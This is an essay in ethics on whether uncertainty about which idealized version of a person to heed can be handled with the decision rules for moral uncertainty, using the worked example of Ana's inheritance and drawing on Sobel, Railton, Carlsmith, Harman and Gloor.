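# Treating uncertainty over a person's idealized versions as moral uncertainty

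## Why one person has many idealized versions

An idealized version of a person is a hypothetical version of that person improved in some respect, for instance by fuller information or longer reflection. Many philosophers hold that what is good for someone, or what someone should value, depends on what such a version would want. This standard gives no single answer when a person has several idealized versions that want different things. One proposal is to use a method from the study of moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is true. The person gives each candidate version a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, and then chooses as someone might who was unsure between moral theories.

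### The appeal to a better-informed self

The simplest account of a person's good, that it consists in getting what the person wants, fails because desires can rest on false beliefs and can leave out things that would benefit the person. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, describe someone who wants to drink from a glass, thinking it holds water, when it holds bleach. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal about what a very powerful AI should aim at, gives a milder case. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A does what Fred asked without helping him. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines someone who has no desire to try pineapple but would love the taste and would benefit from eating some.

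The obvious fix is to ask what the person would want if they knew the facts. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered defining a man's future good as whatever he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. In 1971 John Rawls identified a person's good with the plan they would choose after careful reflection, knowing the relevant facts, including what it would be like to carry the plan out. Sobel traces the idea back further, to John Stuart Mill's test of the competent judge, under which the better of two things for a person is the one they would prefer if they were fully acquainted with both and set moral considerations aside.

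Someone who wants to see a film benefits from looking up the showing times, but their fully informed version already knows the times and so doesn't want to look them up. If a person's good were whatever their fully informed version wants for itself, looking up the times would be worthless to them.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoided this problem by changing the question. Call the actual person A, and call the version with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings A+. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's circumstances. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but cannot tell, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus is not thirsty himself, but he can see that clear liquids would help Lonnie, and he would want to want them if he were in Lonnie's place.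 So clear liquids are good for Lonnie, even if he finds them unappealing. Rosati (1995) called such accounts "ideal advisor" theories. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, describes their question as what a person's fully informed self would have them pursue.

Idealizing a person is easier when they only lack facts. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes people with other problems. Betty feels passionately about a cause, but only because she wants to impress a friend. Harriet has a sadistic wish to see a co-worker fail and wishes she didn't. Denny is about to buy a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity instead if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. Idealizing these people requires deciding which of their present attitudes to keep, as well as correcting their beliefs. Carlsmith uses "idealizing subjectivism" for the view that something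 is valuable for a person because a suitably idealized version of them would value it. On this view, the idealized version's attitudes make the thing valuable for that person, rather than revealing a value it already had.

David Enoch objected in 2005 that this leaves no reason to idealize. People put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct. Likewise, if a person's desires create their good, it is unclear why anyone should improve the desires first. Sobel answers that information and experience help the person accurately understand what each option would be like, so that the desire responds to the option itself and not to a false picture of it. Some philosophers still see no need to idealize in an account of welfare; Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection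 to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, cites Lin as one of them. Sobel's answer seems right about bleach and pineapple. But it justifies a kind of improvement without specifying a single way to carry it out, and a person who can be improved in several ways may have several advisors.

### Too many voices

Fifteen years before that defence, Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. One of his objections has become known as "too many voices". As Muehlhauser and Williamson set it out, the objection starts from the fact that people's outlooks change over time, even with full information. A woman's fully informed versions at thirty and at sixty may judge the same life differently. So she has a series of ideal advisors, one for each moment, and some of them may give conflicting advice.

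A defender could pick one moment and let that advisor speak for the rest, but it is hard to see why any particular moment would be special. A defender could also weigh the advisors' judgements together, but that requires comparing the strength of their preferences. This is the old problem of comparing how strongly two different people want things, now within a single life. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument, lists another possible rebuttal, that a fully informed agent at any period will agree with itself at every other period. That may be true, but it is a substantial claim about human psychology that needs an argument. Muehlhauser and Williamson propose letting the versions vote and trade in a kind of parliament.

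Railton describes a similar but harmless case, in which A+ might find several different sets of wants equally appealing. Several alternatives then tie for best, and A's good is plural. There is only one advisor in this case, and he would be content with any of the tied alternatives. Sobel's case is worse because each advisor may firmly prefer a different alternative, and there is no further advisor to decide between them.

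Rosati adds a reason to doubt that one advisor is enough, even at a single moment. Someone might face a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. According to Norlin's summary, Rosati thinks that fully appreciating either life requires already being a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no character left on which to base a preference. Norlin points out that Rosati does not demonstrate that such an advisor is impossible, which seems fair. Still, the more plausible the worry seems, the more natural it is to consult two advisors instead of the one in the theory.

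A reader who commented on Gwern's reconstruction suggested that if some of a person's well-informed versions recommend life A and others recommend life B, we can simply call the two lives incomparable. Similarly, a definition of baldness need not settle whether every person is bald. This may well be acceptable as an account of what "good for her" means, but it is less useful to someone who has to choose between A and B.

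### How the versions come apart

Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish two ways to describe an idealized agent. One is to list traits, such as perfect logic and unlimited speed of thought. The other is to start from the actual person and work out what they would be like after certain changes or experiences. This second method is called extrapolation, and it idealizes the person through a process of learning and reflection. The result can depend on both what the person is like at the start and which process they go through.

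Sobel attributes disagreement among a person's idealized versions to the point in their life from which each is extrapolated. Someone extrapolated from the month after a parent's death starts with different concerns than the same person extrapolated from ten years later, and more information is not guaranteed to remove the difference.

Extrapolation may be path dependent, meaning that the result depends on both which steps are taken and their order. Carlsmith suggests that even a person who will eventually learn every fact, read every novel and have every relevant experience might reach very different values depending on what came first. Ordinary life is certainly path dependent. In his example, you meet Suzy, who is devoted to the Stoics and is moving to Delaware for medical training. Meeting her leads you to move there too, start reading Seneca and befriend libertarians. Had you met someone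 else that year, you would have read other books and judged later ones in light of them.

In small matters, people know how to control for the order of experiences. In Sobel's careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the taster cleanses their palate between flavours, is equally hungry for each, and tries them in different orders. The closest equivalent for whole lives is a model Sobel discussed in 1994, in which the advisor lives one life, undergoes amnesia, lives the next, and at the end recovers all the memories together. Sobel doubted that this would work, because suddenly remembering a life from a changed point of view may be very unlike living it, and the procedure might drive the advisor mad.

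Railton's argument for a definite A+ starts with limited changes of belief. He says we have fairly definite answers about how such a change would alter a person's desires. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving for it. A huge change of belief is only a long sequence of limited ones, so perhaps we can go step by step to A+. This works if the order of the steps makes no difference in the end, which Railton admits is "a big 'if'".

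Nobody knows how much a person's idealized versions would differ. The evidence for path dependence comes from ordinary lives, in which people have time to see only a small part of what there is to see. Much longer extrapolations might converge on the same values from almost any starting point. Carlsmith allows for this, and adds that there could be wide areas of agreement even without full convergence. For example, few of a person's idealized versions will want to eat as many bricks as possible. The arguments do establish that convergence is a hoped-for outcome rather than part of the idea of an idealized version.

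The last source of disagreement is the choice of procedure. One procedure gives the person full information and stops. Another has them adjust their principles and intuitions until the two fit, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. A third has many imagined copies of the person argue, bet and vote. The details of the procedure can determine which values the person ends up with. Suppose a novel reliably turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, and an altruist learns it would do the same to her. If her idealization includes reading it, the resulting version will regard the book as a revelation, while a version who hasn't read it will probably regard it as brainwashing she was lucky to avoid. Each version approves of the procedure that produced her, so their approval cannot settle which procedure is right.

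She could fall back on the procedure she prefers now. But Carlsmith suspects that people's preferences about procedures may also depend on the weather, what they ate for breakfast, and the order in which they read certain books. He concludes that idealizing subjectivism is poorly suited to providing a privileged standard of value, especially without strong empirical assumptions. He allows, though, that people can choose how much authority to give their various hypothetical selves. A person can share his worries about procedures without drawing that conclusion, and instead be unsure which idealized version of themselves to listen to.

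### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky introduced terms for the ways an extrapolation can go wrong or end up far from its starting point. He was working on how an AI might extrapolate humanity's wishes, but he defined the terms for a single person. They are useful even though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Yudkowsky calls what you would want after extrapolation your volition, and it has spread when the extrapolation has several probable results. For example, there might be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, rather than a predictable yes or no. The uncertainty could come from quantum randomness, from a fact that is already fixed but unknown, or from a calculation too hard to carry out. Improving a person can reduce or increase spread. Someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were a nicer person.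 Spread increases when someone is unsure what kind of person to become, because that uncertainty carries into hundreds of further decisions.

Muddle is self-contradiction among a person's extrapolated wishes. If you would not want a banana once you got it, but would complain indignantly if you didn't get it, your volition is muddled, and more information about bananas will not resolve the contradiction.

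Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, the person would readily agree with the wish, as when Fred asks for box B once he is told where the diamond is. At medium distance, the wish would become obvious only after long education and argument. Yudkowsky's example is a Fred who means to murder Steve, supposedly to protect others but really out of hatred. Once he had outgrown the hatred, the plan would horrify him. At long distance, the present person finds the wish "blankly incomprehensible", which is different from finding it outrageous.

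To illustrate how far an idealized version can be from the actual person, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. In this "galaxy Joe's" ideal world, intricate patterns of light bounce off tiny mirror-like machines and compute something for which the present Joe has no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is kind of like happiness, and also like abstract jazz. It is probably not conscious. The present Joe would rather make a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a ridiculously serious mistake. It is unclear whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or his values have gone wrong. By hypothesis, the present Joe would agree with him after going through the same process, but that doesn't settle the question, since the altruist would also agree with the egoist novel after reading it.

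Even a smaller gap between a person and their idealized self can cause trouble. In Zhuang's example, David might come to love music if he had full information, and would then want his actual self to go to a nearby festival. But the actual David may not care for music at all, and Zhuang doubts that his idealized self's wishes give him any reason to go. According to Norlin, Rosati similarly argues that someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie just because a chocolate-obsessed version of her would like her to. A defender of ideal advisors can reply that a good advisor would take the actual person's tastes into account, as Lonnie-Plus does. This reply is strong in the pie case, but it gets weaker as the advisor's concerns move further from anything the person could recognize.

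Yudkowsky thought that a distant version should still carry some weight, but that its "do this" should lose force with distance much faster than its "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can grasp. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

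### Choosing under moral uncertainty

Frank Jackson's case of Jill, a doctor, shows how acting on uncertain information differs from acting on the most likely guess. Her patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns a value of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to relief and −100 to death. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an average value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has a value of 90. Jill should prescribe A, even though she is certain that one of the other drugs would be better.

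Jill is unsure about a medical fact, whereas moral uncertainty arises when someone knows the facts but is unsure which moral principles are true, for example whether it can ever be right to kill one person to save five. Some philosophers think this uncertainty makes no difference to what a person ought to do, which depends on the true principles whether or not anyone knows them. Others reply that people have to act on the beliefs they have, and these philosophers have worked out rules for doing so. The rules often use choiceworthiness scores, which measure how strongly a moral theory favours each option. The proposal about idealized versions uses the same rules but replaces the moral theories with a person's idealized versions.

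Three of these rules matter here. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness means choosing the option with the highest average score across the versions, weighted by the credence in each. My favourite theory means acting only on the version in which the person has the most credence. A moral parliament is an imagined assembly in which each version has delegates in proportion to the credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote.

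### Ana's inheritance

Ana has inherited a large sum and must irrevocably commit all of it to one of four uses before she can find out what sort of person she will become. She would like to do what a wiser Ana would want her to do, but as far as she can tell, there are three candidates for this wiser Ana.

Ana's reflection leads to the Carer if it draws on the years she spent looking after sick relatives, and to the Scholar if it draws on her studies. The Stranger comes from a much longer extrapolation, at what Yudkowsky would call long distance. The present Ana cannot understand the Stranger's values, and no explanation she could follow would change that. Her credence is 0.5 that she should heed the Carer, 0.4 the Scholar and 0.1 the Stranger.

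The first use, Care, pays for nursing people who cannot afford it. Library endows a research library. Project is what the Stranger wants, and Ana can describe it only as a list of instructions whose point escapes her. College founds a school of nursing with a serious research collection, which is neither the Carer's first choice nor the Scholar's, though both think well of it. The scores are:

| Version | Credence | Care | Library | Project | College |
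|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carer | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Scholar | 0.4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Stranger | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1000 | 0 |

In Yudkowsky's terms, Ana's volition has "spread", because three quite different results are real possibilities. It has no "muddle", because each version of her knows what she wants. College resembles Jill's drug A in that Ana can be sure that, whichever version she should heed, some other option would score higher.

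The table provisionally assumes that all the scores share a scale, so that a point from the Carer counts as much as a point from the Scholar or the Stranger. On that assumption, the Project matters to the Stranger a hundred times as much as Care matters to the Carer. The assumption is a large one, because Ana could know each version's preferences in full detail without learning how to convert one version's points into another's. Sobel's critics would need the same conversion rate to add up the voices of a single life.

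## What a person is uncertain about when these versions disagree

Ana's credence of 0.5 in the Carer could come from several kinds of ignorance. She might not know how her reflection would turn out, or she might know how it would turn out but not whether to trust it. The difference matters because philosophers devised the rules for moral uncertainty with one kind in mind.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate moral uncertainty with Alice, who has £20 to spend. She could eat at a pleasant restaurant or buy four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows exactly what the money would do in each case, but she doesn't know whether she is obliged to buy the nets, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Her case suggests testing whether Ana would still be unsure about anything if she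 knew every descriptive fact, including who she would become through each way of reflecting.

### Four situations

Suppose first that Ana has settled on one procedure, ten years of reading and conversation starting from who she is today, and that it would turn her into exactly one version, but she doesn't know which. Call this the unknown result. Her uncertainty here is ordinary factual uncertainty. Her 0.5 is like a credence about a long sum that nobody has worked out, and a good enough model of her mind would let her replace it with 1 or 0. Under idealizing subjectivism she is also unsure what is good for her, which sounds like an evaluative question, but that doubt comes entirely from her doubt about psychology. Jill's doubt about which drug to prescribe likewise came from uncertainty about facts.

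Suppose that the ten years could end with any of the three versions, depending on chance events such as whom Ana meets in the first month. If she is really going to spend ten years this way, one version will eventually appear, and until then she is uncertain about a future event. In most ideal advisor theories, however, the ten years are only hypothetical. There may then be no fact about which version Ana would have become, just as there is probably no fact about how a coin would have landed if someone had tossed it yesterday, only an even chance of each side. For Ana, there may be only a 0.5 chance of the Carer, a 0.4 chance of the Scholar and a 0.1 chance of the Stranger. She could then know these chances exactly and have nothing left to find out, so the weights would no longer measure her ignorance.

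In a third situation, unknown authority, Ana knows for certain which procedure leads to which version, but not which procedure she should trust. She passes the same test as Alice because she has all the descriptive facts and is still unsure. Her doubt is about what to value rather than a duty to anyone, but MacAskill and colleagues use "moral" broadly, for what a person ought to do all things considered, so in their sense Ana is morally uncertain. But her credence can be right or wrong only if one of the procedures actually has the authority.

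Perhaps nothing about Ana or the world makes one procedure the right one. In that case, there is no fact for her to be ignorant of, and 0.5 cannot be her credence in it. She may still feel torn, and the numbers could record how much weight she wants to give each version, but they would not measure uncertainty.

A real person could easily be in more than one of these situations at once. For instance, they might doubt both which procedure to trust and what it would produce.

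### Defining value or finding it out

The unknown result is purely factual only if idealization defines what is good for Ana. Idealization might instead be a way of finding out what is good for her. Muehlhauser and Williamson use this distinction to separate ideal advisor theories, which define value, from what they call Personal CEV, the extrapolation of a single person's wishes for an AI to use. A definition of value has to give an unambiguous and plausible answer in every case, but a method of finding out what someone values can be useful even if its answers are rough or it sometimes gives none. They concede that a parliament of versions may be inadequate as a definition of value, but they think they would learn about their own values from knowing how their parliament had voted.

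When two working watches show different times, we conclude that at least one is wrong, and we still assume there is a correct time. If idealized versions are like watches, the disagreement between the Carer and the Scholar is evidence that at least one procedure is misleading, and Ana's credences are about which version to believe. In the case of the unknown result, she could learn that her chosen procedure leads to the Carer and still wonder whether the Carer is right.

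People do seem able to ask this. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, discusses an objection by Andy Egan that depends on it. Ava believes that eating meat is wrong, but thinks the belief might be mistaken even if it would survive full information, imagination and careful reflection. Her thought seems coherent, yet it would be a contradiction if "mistaken" meant "would not survive idealization". Simon Blackburn replied that replacing a false belief with a true one is always an improvement, so a fully improved person has no false beliefs. Beddor objects that this makes the account circular, because idealization now includes removing moral error. Blackburn's reply would not help Ana either, because she would learn only that the right version of herself is the one with the right values.

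In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article, Yudkowsky describes a way to have both a definition and a method. A perfect chess move is one that a search through every possible continuation would select. Nobody can run that search, but the definition is precise, so programmers can start approximating it. Similarly, ten years of reflection might define what is good for Ana, while a weekend's thought gives her an estimate of it. The comparison is limited because the rules of chess already determine which positions are won, and Ana has nothing corresponding to those rules until something determines which ten years count.

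### The view that moral uncertainty is irrelevant

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that what a person should do usually depends on their non-moral beliefs and the moral view that is actually true, not on their moral credences. She calls this view Actualism and the opposing view Uncertaintism.

In one of Harman's cases, Barbara, a police officer, has promised to practise her shooting. She is 90% sure that the range is empty but has a 10% credence that a cleaner is behind the targets. She obviously shouldn't shoot. In another case, Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to some conservative speeches, he comes to have a 10% credence that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong, though he hasn't changed his mind about any non-moral facts. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, an Uncertaintist must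 tell Bob to break his promise. Harman thinks that he should teach Sue to drive, and that she could reasonably resent him if he didn't.

Harman's main argument is about blame. If moral credences determine what people should do, then someone who is certain of a false moral view does as they should when they act on it, and nobody can blame them for it. Her counterexample is Max, who kills innocent people to protect his Mafia family's finances and sincerely believes this is his duty. Harman regards him as a clear case of someone who deserves blame, so she concludes that Uncertaintism is false. Andrew Sepielli replied in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* (2017) that the relevant credences are the ones a person epistemically ought to have. Harman had already argued that if other people's testimony can justify false moral beliefs, Max's certainty might be justified, and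 she would still blame him.

When Ana doesn't know which version her procedure leads to, she is like Barbara, who doesn't know whether anyone is behind the targets. An Actualist can let both credences guide action. So can Hedden, although *Does mite make right?* (2016) argues that the search for a theory of decision under normative uncertainty is doomed. One of his reasons is that normative facts are accessible in principle, whereas descriptive facts may not be. What Ana would want after ten years of reflection is a descriptive fact, and a highly inaccessible one. So she can use the rules for moral uncertainty without first refuting those who think moral uncertainty is irrelevant.

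If idealizing subjectivism were true of morality as well as of a person's own good, Bob's doubt would also be about what an idealized version of him would want. That is a non-moral fact, so Bob would be in the same position as Barbara, and the contrast between the two cases would disappear. An Actualist who wants to keep the contrast has to deny that Bob's obligations to Sue depend on what an idealized version of him would want.

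Unknown authority is a harder case. Ana's doubt is evaluative, and an Actualist would presumably tell her to heed whichever procedure really has authority, but she can't follow that advice. The argument from blame is weaker here than in Max's case. If Ana endows a library when she should have heeded the Carer, she has made a mistake about her own values, but she doesn't seem to have wronged anyone.

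Harman has another argument that doesn't mention blame. Mary believes that a bad way of reasoning is good, but she still shouldn't accept a conclusion just because she sees that this reasoning leads to it. By analogy, trusting a bad way of reflecting would give Ana no reason to act on its results. This seems right about someone who is certain and mistaken, but Ana is merely unsure, which makes her more like George. George reasons well, but then someone he respects tells him that his kind of reasoning is bad, and he ends up with a 10% credence that it is. Harman finds it plausible that George should now be less confident of his conclusion, though she warns that belief and action may differ here. If George should hedge a little, it isn't clear why Ana shouldn't.

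On her view, evaluative advice can also matter as evidence about what an act would do. Suppose Betsy can press a red button but doesn't know what it does. An advisor whose moral views she knows to be sound tells her that there is a 10% chance that pressing it is gravely wrong. Betsy should refrain, because she has learned that the button might kill or seriously harm someone. Similarly, if Ana knew that the Carer was horrified by the Project, she might suspect that it would hurt people in some way she had missed, even if she was unsure whether to share the Carer's values.

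### Certainty and importance

Ana's table separates how sure she is of each version from how much is at stake for it. Non-cognitivists have trouble accounting for both, because they hold that moral judgements are desires, or something like desires, and not beliefs. MacAskill and colleagues point out that a desire varies only in strength, while a moral judgement varies in what they call certitude and importance. Someone might be nearly certain that bodily pleasure has moderate value and doubtful that an autonomous life has great value. If the strength of the desire represents importance, nothing is left to represent certitude, and vice versa.

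A non-cognitivist could say that people are certain of a judgement to the extent that new information wouldn't change it. But someone whose strong opinions change with the newspaper they read is certain of judgements that new information would easily change. A non-cognitivist could instead treat the importance of keeping promises as the strength of your desire to keep them, and your certitude as the strength of your desire to have that desire. But if a demon would harm your family unless you desired to keep your promises, you would badly want to have that desire without being any surer than before that you had a reason to keep them.

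In James Lenman's solution, someone who wonders whether an act is wrong is wondering whether an idealized version of themselves would disapprove of it. Certitude is the strength of the person's belief about what their idealized version would want, and importance is the strength of the idealized version's own attitude. This gives the theory the two independent quantities it needs and matches the layout of Ana's table quite closely.

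MacAskill and colleagues argue that Lenman's account still leaves out one kind of doubt. A non-cognitivist has to describe the advisor in purely factual terms, for instance as a fully informed and clever version of the person, because an advisor with the correct moral views would make the account circular. Doubts about what the advisor wants are then empirical. But a person could be certain that their informed and clever self would approve of an act and still be unsure whether the act was right, and Lenman has no way to represent that doubt. He can describe Ana's uncertainty when the result is unknown, but not when she knows what each advisor wants and is unsure which to heed.

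Michael Ridge tries to fill the gap by making certitude also depend on how strongly the person desires to do what the advisor would approve of, compared with their other desires. This has odd consequences. When people fall in love, they gain strong new desires, so their desire to follow the advisor becomes relatively weaker, and on this account they become less certain of all their moral judgements. A stronger craving for ice cream would have the same effect. Ridge could measure the desire in absolute terms instead, but then depression, which weakens desires generally, would eliminate moral certainty. Desire also has no maximum strength that could correspond to a credence of 1.

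Other non-cognitivists don't appeal to an advisor. Sepielli proposes that moral judgement is an attitude of being for blaming people, so someone who is strongly for mildly blaming people for an act is very sure that the act is a minor wrong. MacAskill and colleagues object that depression could weaken this attitude too. Beddor similarly holds that moral uncertainty is the degree to which a person plans to adopt attitudes such as blame and resentment, but it is not obvious that plans come in degrees. *Moral Uncertainty* concludes that accommodating moral uncertainty is surprisingly difficult for non-cognitivists, though perhaps not impossible, which seems fair. The appeal to an advisor succeeds only in part, because it represents uncertainty about what the advisor wants but not about whether to listen to the advisor.

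An idealizing subjectivist might not mind this. If the advisor's wants make things good for Ana, then she has nothing left to doubt once she knows what they are. But this reply works only if something has already picked out one of the many candidate advisors.

### Can anything single out one idealization?

Carlsmith approaches this problem through Clippy, an imaginary robot whose only aim is to make paperclips. Clippy's programmers wrote this aim in an identifiable place in its design, so they could make Clippy far more knowledgeable and check that they had not changed its values. Humans have no identifiable place where their values are written. Their desires, habits and principles are tangled together, and idealization is supposed to turn them into a coherent set of values. Saying that the right procedure is the one that preserves a person's values therefore does not help, because there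 is no settled set of values to preserve until the procedure has run.

If the facts alone can single out a privileged procedure, full information looks like the best candidate, because a fully informed person has learned everything there is to learn. But Carlsmith asks whether someone deciding whether to put down their old dog should consult the superintelligent being the dog would become if it knew everything. Few people would think so, which leaves the problem of explaining why the corresponding being has authority over a human. He also argues that information cannot settle conflicts between things a person wants for their own sake. On the view he takes from David Hume, people can learn from facts how to get what they want, but not what to want in the first place. So if Ana can't work out how to weigh nursing against scholarship from what she knows now, she couldn't do so with complete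 knowledge either.

Adding detail to the procedure makes the problem worse. People seeking reflective equilibrium have to decide how much a simple principle counts against a strong intuition. Scientists can justify preferring simple theories if such theories tend to be true. People seeking reflective equilibrium can't use that justification if the procedure's output is right only because the procedure produced it.

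Ana might instead say that the right procedure is the one she now favours. But she may not favour any single one, and she can't resolve that by idealizing herself, just as a group that disagrees about voting systems can't settle the matter by using the best system. Carlsmith also asks why preferences about procedures should overrule other preferences. Harriet's spite towards her co-worker and her wish to be rid of it are both desires, and it isn't obvious why the second should win just because it is about the first. This approach also implies that people can't be wrong about which procedure is right. Yet someone who learns that their favourite way of reflecting would make them abandon a value they cherish may treat that as a reason to distrust that way of reflecting. Some people would even choose a procedure that locked in their present errors.

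Saying that they wouldn't choose it if they were wiser appeals to their idealized attitudes, so we still need to know which idealization makes them wiser. The wiser person's own approval can't settle that, as the case of the egoist novel showed. Carlsmith notes that someone who brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips could make you look back on the brainwashing as seeing the light.

Building in safeguards raises a similar difficulty. Suppose that what is valuable for you is whatever ten copies of you would want after thinking for a thousand years, where no copy takes a step of reasoning unless ten more copies would endorse it after thinking about that step for another thousand years. You could just as well choose a hundred copies, a billion years, or another level of checking. Carlsmith compares this to a game of naming the largest number. The procedure's output is supposed to be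 the truth about what you should value, but for any procedure you name, it seems that a better one could catch its mistakes. Carlsmith isn't worried about practical limits, since nobody has to run the procedure.

These arguments shift the burden of proof to anyone who assumes that there is a right answer, as someone in the situation of unknown authority does. Each of the obvious ways to supply one has failed. But the arguments don't prove that no procedure has authority. All the reasonable procedures might converge, and then it wouldn't matter which one Ana picked.

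Carlsmith suggests that a person might simply tolerate disagreement among their idealized versions, since the points on which the versions agree could still guide many choices. Even if Ana's versions differ, the world that any of them would create might be better, by her current standards, than the one she would create without further reflection. People who disagree about the best voting system can still all reject one under which everybody loses horribly. This is a good reply to the worry that without a single right version every choice is equally good, because Ana's versions would certainly agree in rejecting some choices, such as spending her inheritance on bricks to eat.

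Agreement doesn't help her choose, though, because the three versions never all rank one of her four options strictly above another. She could look for a majority, but then she has to decide how to count the versions. A hundred slight variations on the Scholar shouldn't outvote the Carer merely because there are more of them.

### Replacing the term "moral uncertainty"

In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor asks what people can be uncertain about if there are no objective moral truths. One answer is their "idealized values", or what they would value if they were perfectly wise and informed. He thinks the phrase "moral uncertainty" conflates several conditions, and he proposes three more precise concepts to replace it.

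A person who defers to moral reflection gives less weight to their present intuitions and lets their idealized values decide. This makes most sense if those values are, as Gloor puts it, "here for me to discover", which requires a single fact about what the person would conclude after open-minded reflection. There is such a fact for Ana in the unknown result.

By contrast, a person has under-defined values if no way of identifying what they value is uniquely correct, even given everything there is to know about them. They might remain undecided after learning everything, or small changes in the set-up might lead them to adopt quite different values, each time with confidence. So if Ana's hypothetical ten years could make her a Carer or a Scholar depending on whom she met, Gloor would count her values as under-defined rather than hidden from her.

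His remaining concept, metaethical uncertainty, is uncertainty about whether there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. His earlier essay, *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension* (2022), argued that people who are morally uncertain cannot also be confident that such truths exist. Some people nevertheless act as though such truths exist, because they feel that their actions would matter less otherwise. Deferring to reflection is reasonable for someone who is unsure, because a wiser self has the best chance of finding an objective moral truth if there is one, and the wiser self's values may still mean something to the person if there isn't.

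Gloor thinks that idealized values are partly discovered and partly chosen, and that people underrate how much is chosen. To show why, he imagines a nearly perfect place to reflect, such as a house by a lake, with an AI advisor and simulated copies of yourself who can read the same books in a different order. You would still have many judgement calls to make. Years alone might distort your thinking, but any companions you brought would influence it. Without the need to compete for status, you might think more carefully, or you might drift towards extreme values that you could never live by. And because the rest of the world would be on pause, with nobody to lift out of poverty, ethics might come to feel less like a mission and more like a personal project, such as writing a novel.

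This last point could decide Ana's case. In a house by a lake where nobody is ever ill, Ana might never become the Carer, and it is hard to tell whether living there would have removed a bias or cut her off from what she cares about. Gloor adds that if people are competent to make such judgments before they start to reflect, it is unclear why they shouldn't form some of their other convictions early too.

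He doesn't think under-defined values are a defect in themselves. He compares morality to athletic fitness, which could mean the fitness of a marathon runner or of a sprinter. No fact determines which of them is truly fit, and an athlete who trains for the marathon isn't making a mistake. Problems arise when values are under-defined by accident. A person might hold off on forming convictions because they expect reflection to reveal the answer, when they would have acted differently had they known there might not be one.

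None of Gloor's three concepts exactly matches unknown authority, which may be a point in favour of his scheme. If Ana's own attitudes determine which procedure to trust, her doubt is about a psychological fact, as in the unknown result. If an objective truth about value determines it, she is relying on the kind of truth that metaethical uncertainty is about. If nothing determines it, her values are under-defined. She might still convene a moral parliament then, but Gloor says this would be an ad hoc way of coping with indecision and would not reflect factual uncertainty.

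## Whether the weights are credences or shares of influence

Gloor's remark about parliaments also affects how to read the numbers in Ana's table. If she convenes a parliament because she is undecided, it reflects no factual uncertainty, but she could still give the Carer half the delegates, the Scholar two fifths and the Stranger a tenth. The numbers 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would then be shares of influence rather than credences. Ana would be giving each version that much say in the decision as a matter of policy or fairness, whether or not any of them is right.

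Writers on moral uncertainty use weights both as credences and as shares of influence, sometimes under the same name. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, use "moral credence" mainly as a proxy for the proportion of people in a group who favour a moral theory, though they add that it can also express one person's confidence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, treat a morally uncertain person as a set of parts, each committed to a different theory, that bargain with each other. The more credence the person has in a theory, the more bargaining power its part has, so the credence works like a share of influence.

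### Telling the two apart

Evidence should change a credence, but it need not change a share of influence. If two sisters each own half a house, learning that one has better judgement doesn't give her more of the house. Suppose Ana finds letters showing that she spent years looking after her relatives mostly out of guilt. If 0.5 is her credence that she should heed the Carer, who grew out of those years, the letters may be a reason to lower it. If 0.5 is the Carer's share, the letters give her no reason to change it unless her policy for setting shares takes such evidence into account. She might still change the shares for other reasons, such as feeling that she owes her neglected scholarly side a turn.

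Credences and shares can also behave differently when a version splits. Suppose the Scholar turns out to be two versions, a historian and a mathematician, who score all four options identically. Ana has learned nothing about whether to heed a scholar, so her credences in the two must add up to 0.4. (Following the most probable version can still give a different answer after the split, because that rule depends on each version's own credence.) Shares need not keep the same total. If Ana gives every version an equal say, her scholarly side goes from a third of the decision to a half. If she gives her scholarly side 0.4 as a block, nothing changes. So a total that grows when a version splits can't be a credence, but one that stays the same could be either a credence or a share.

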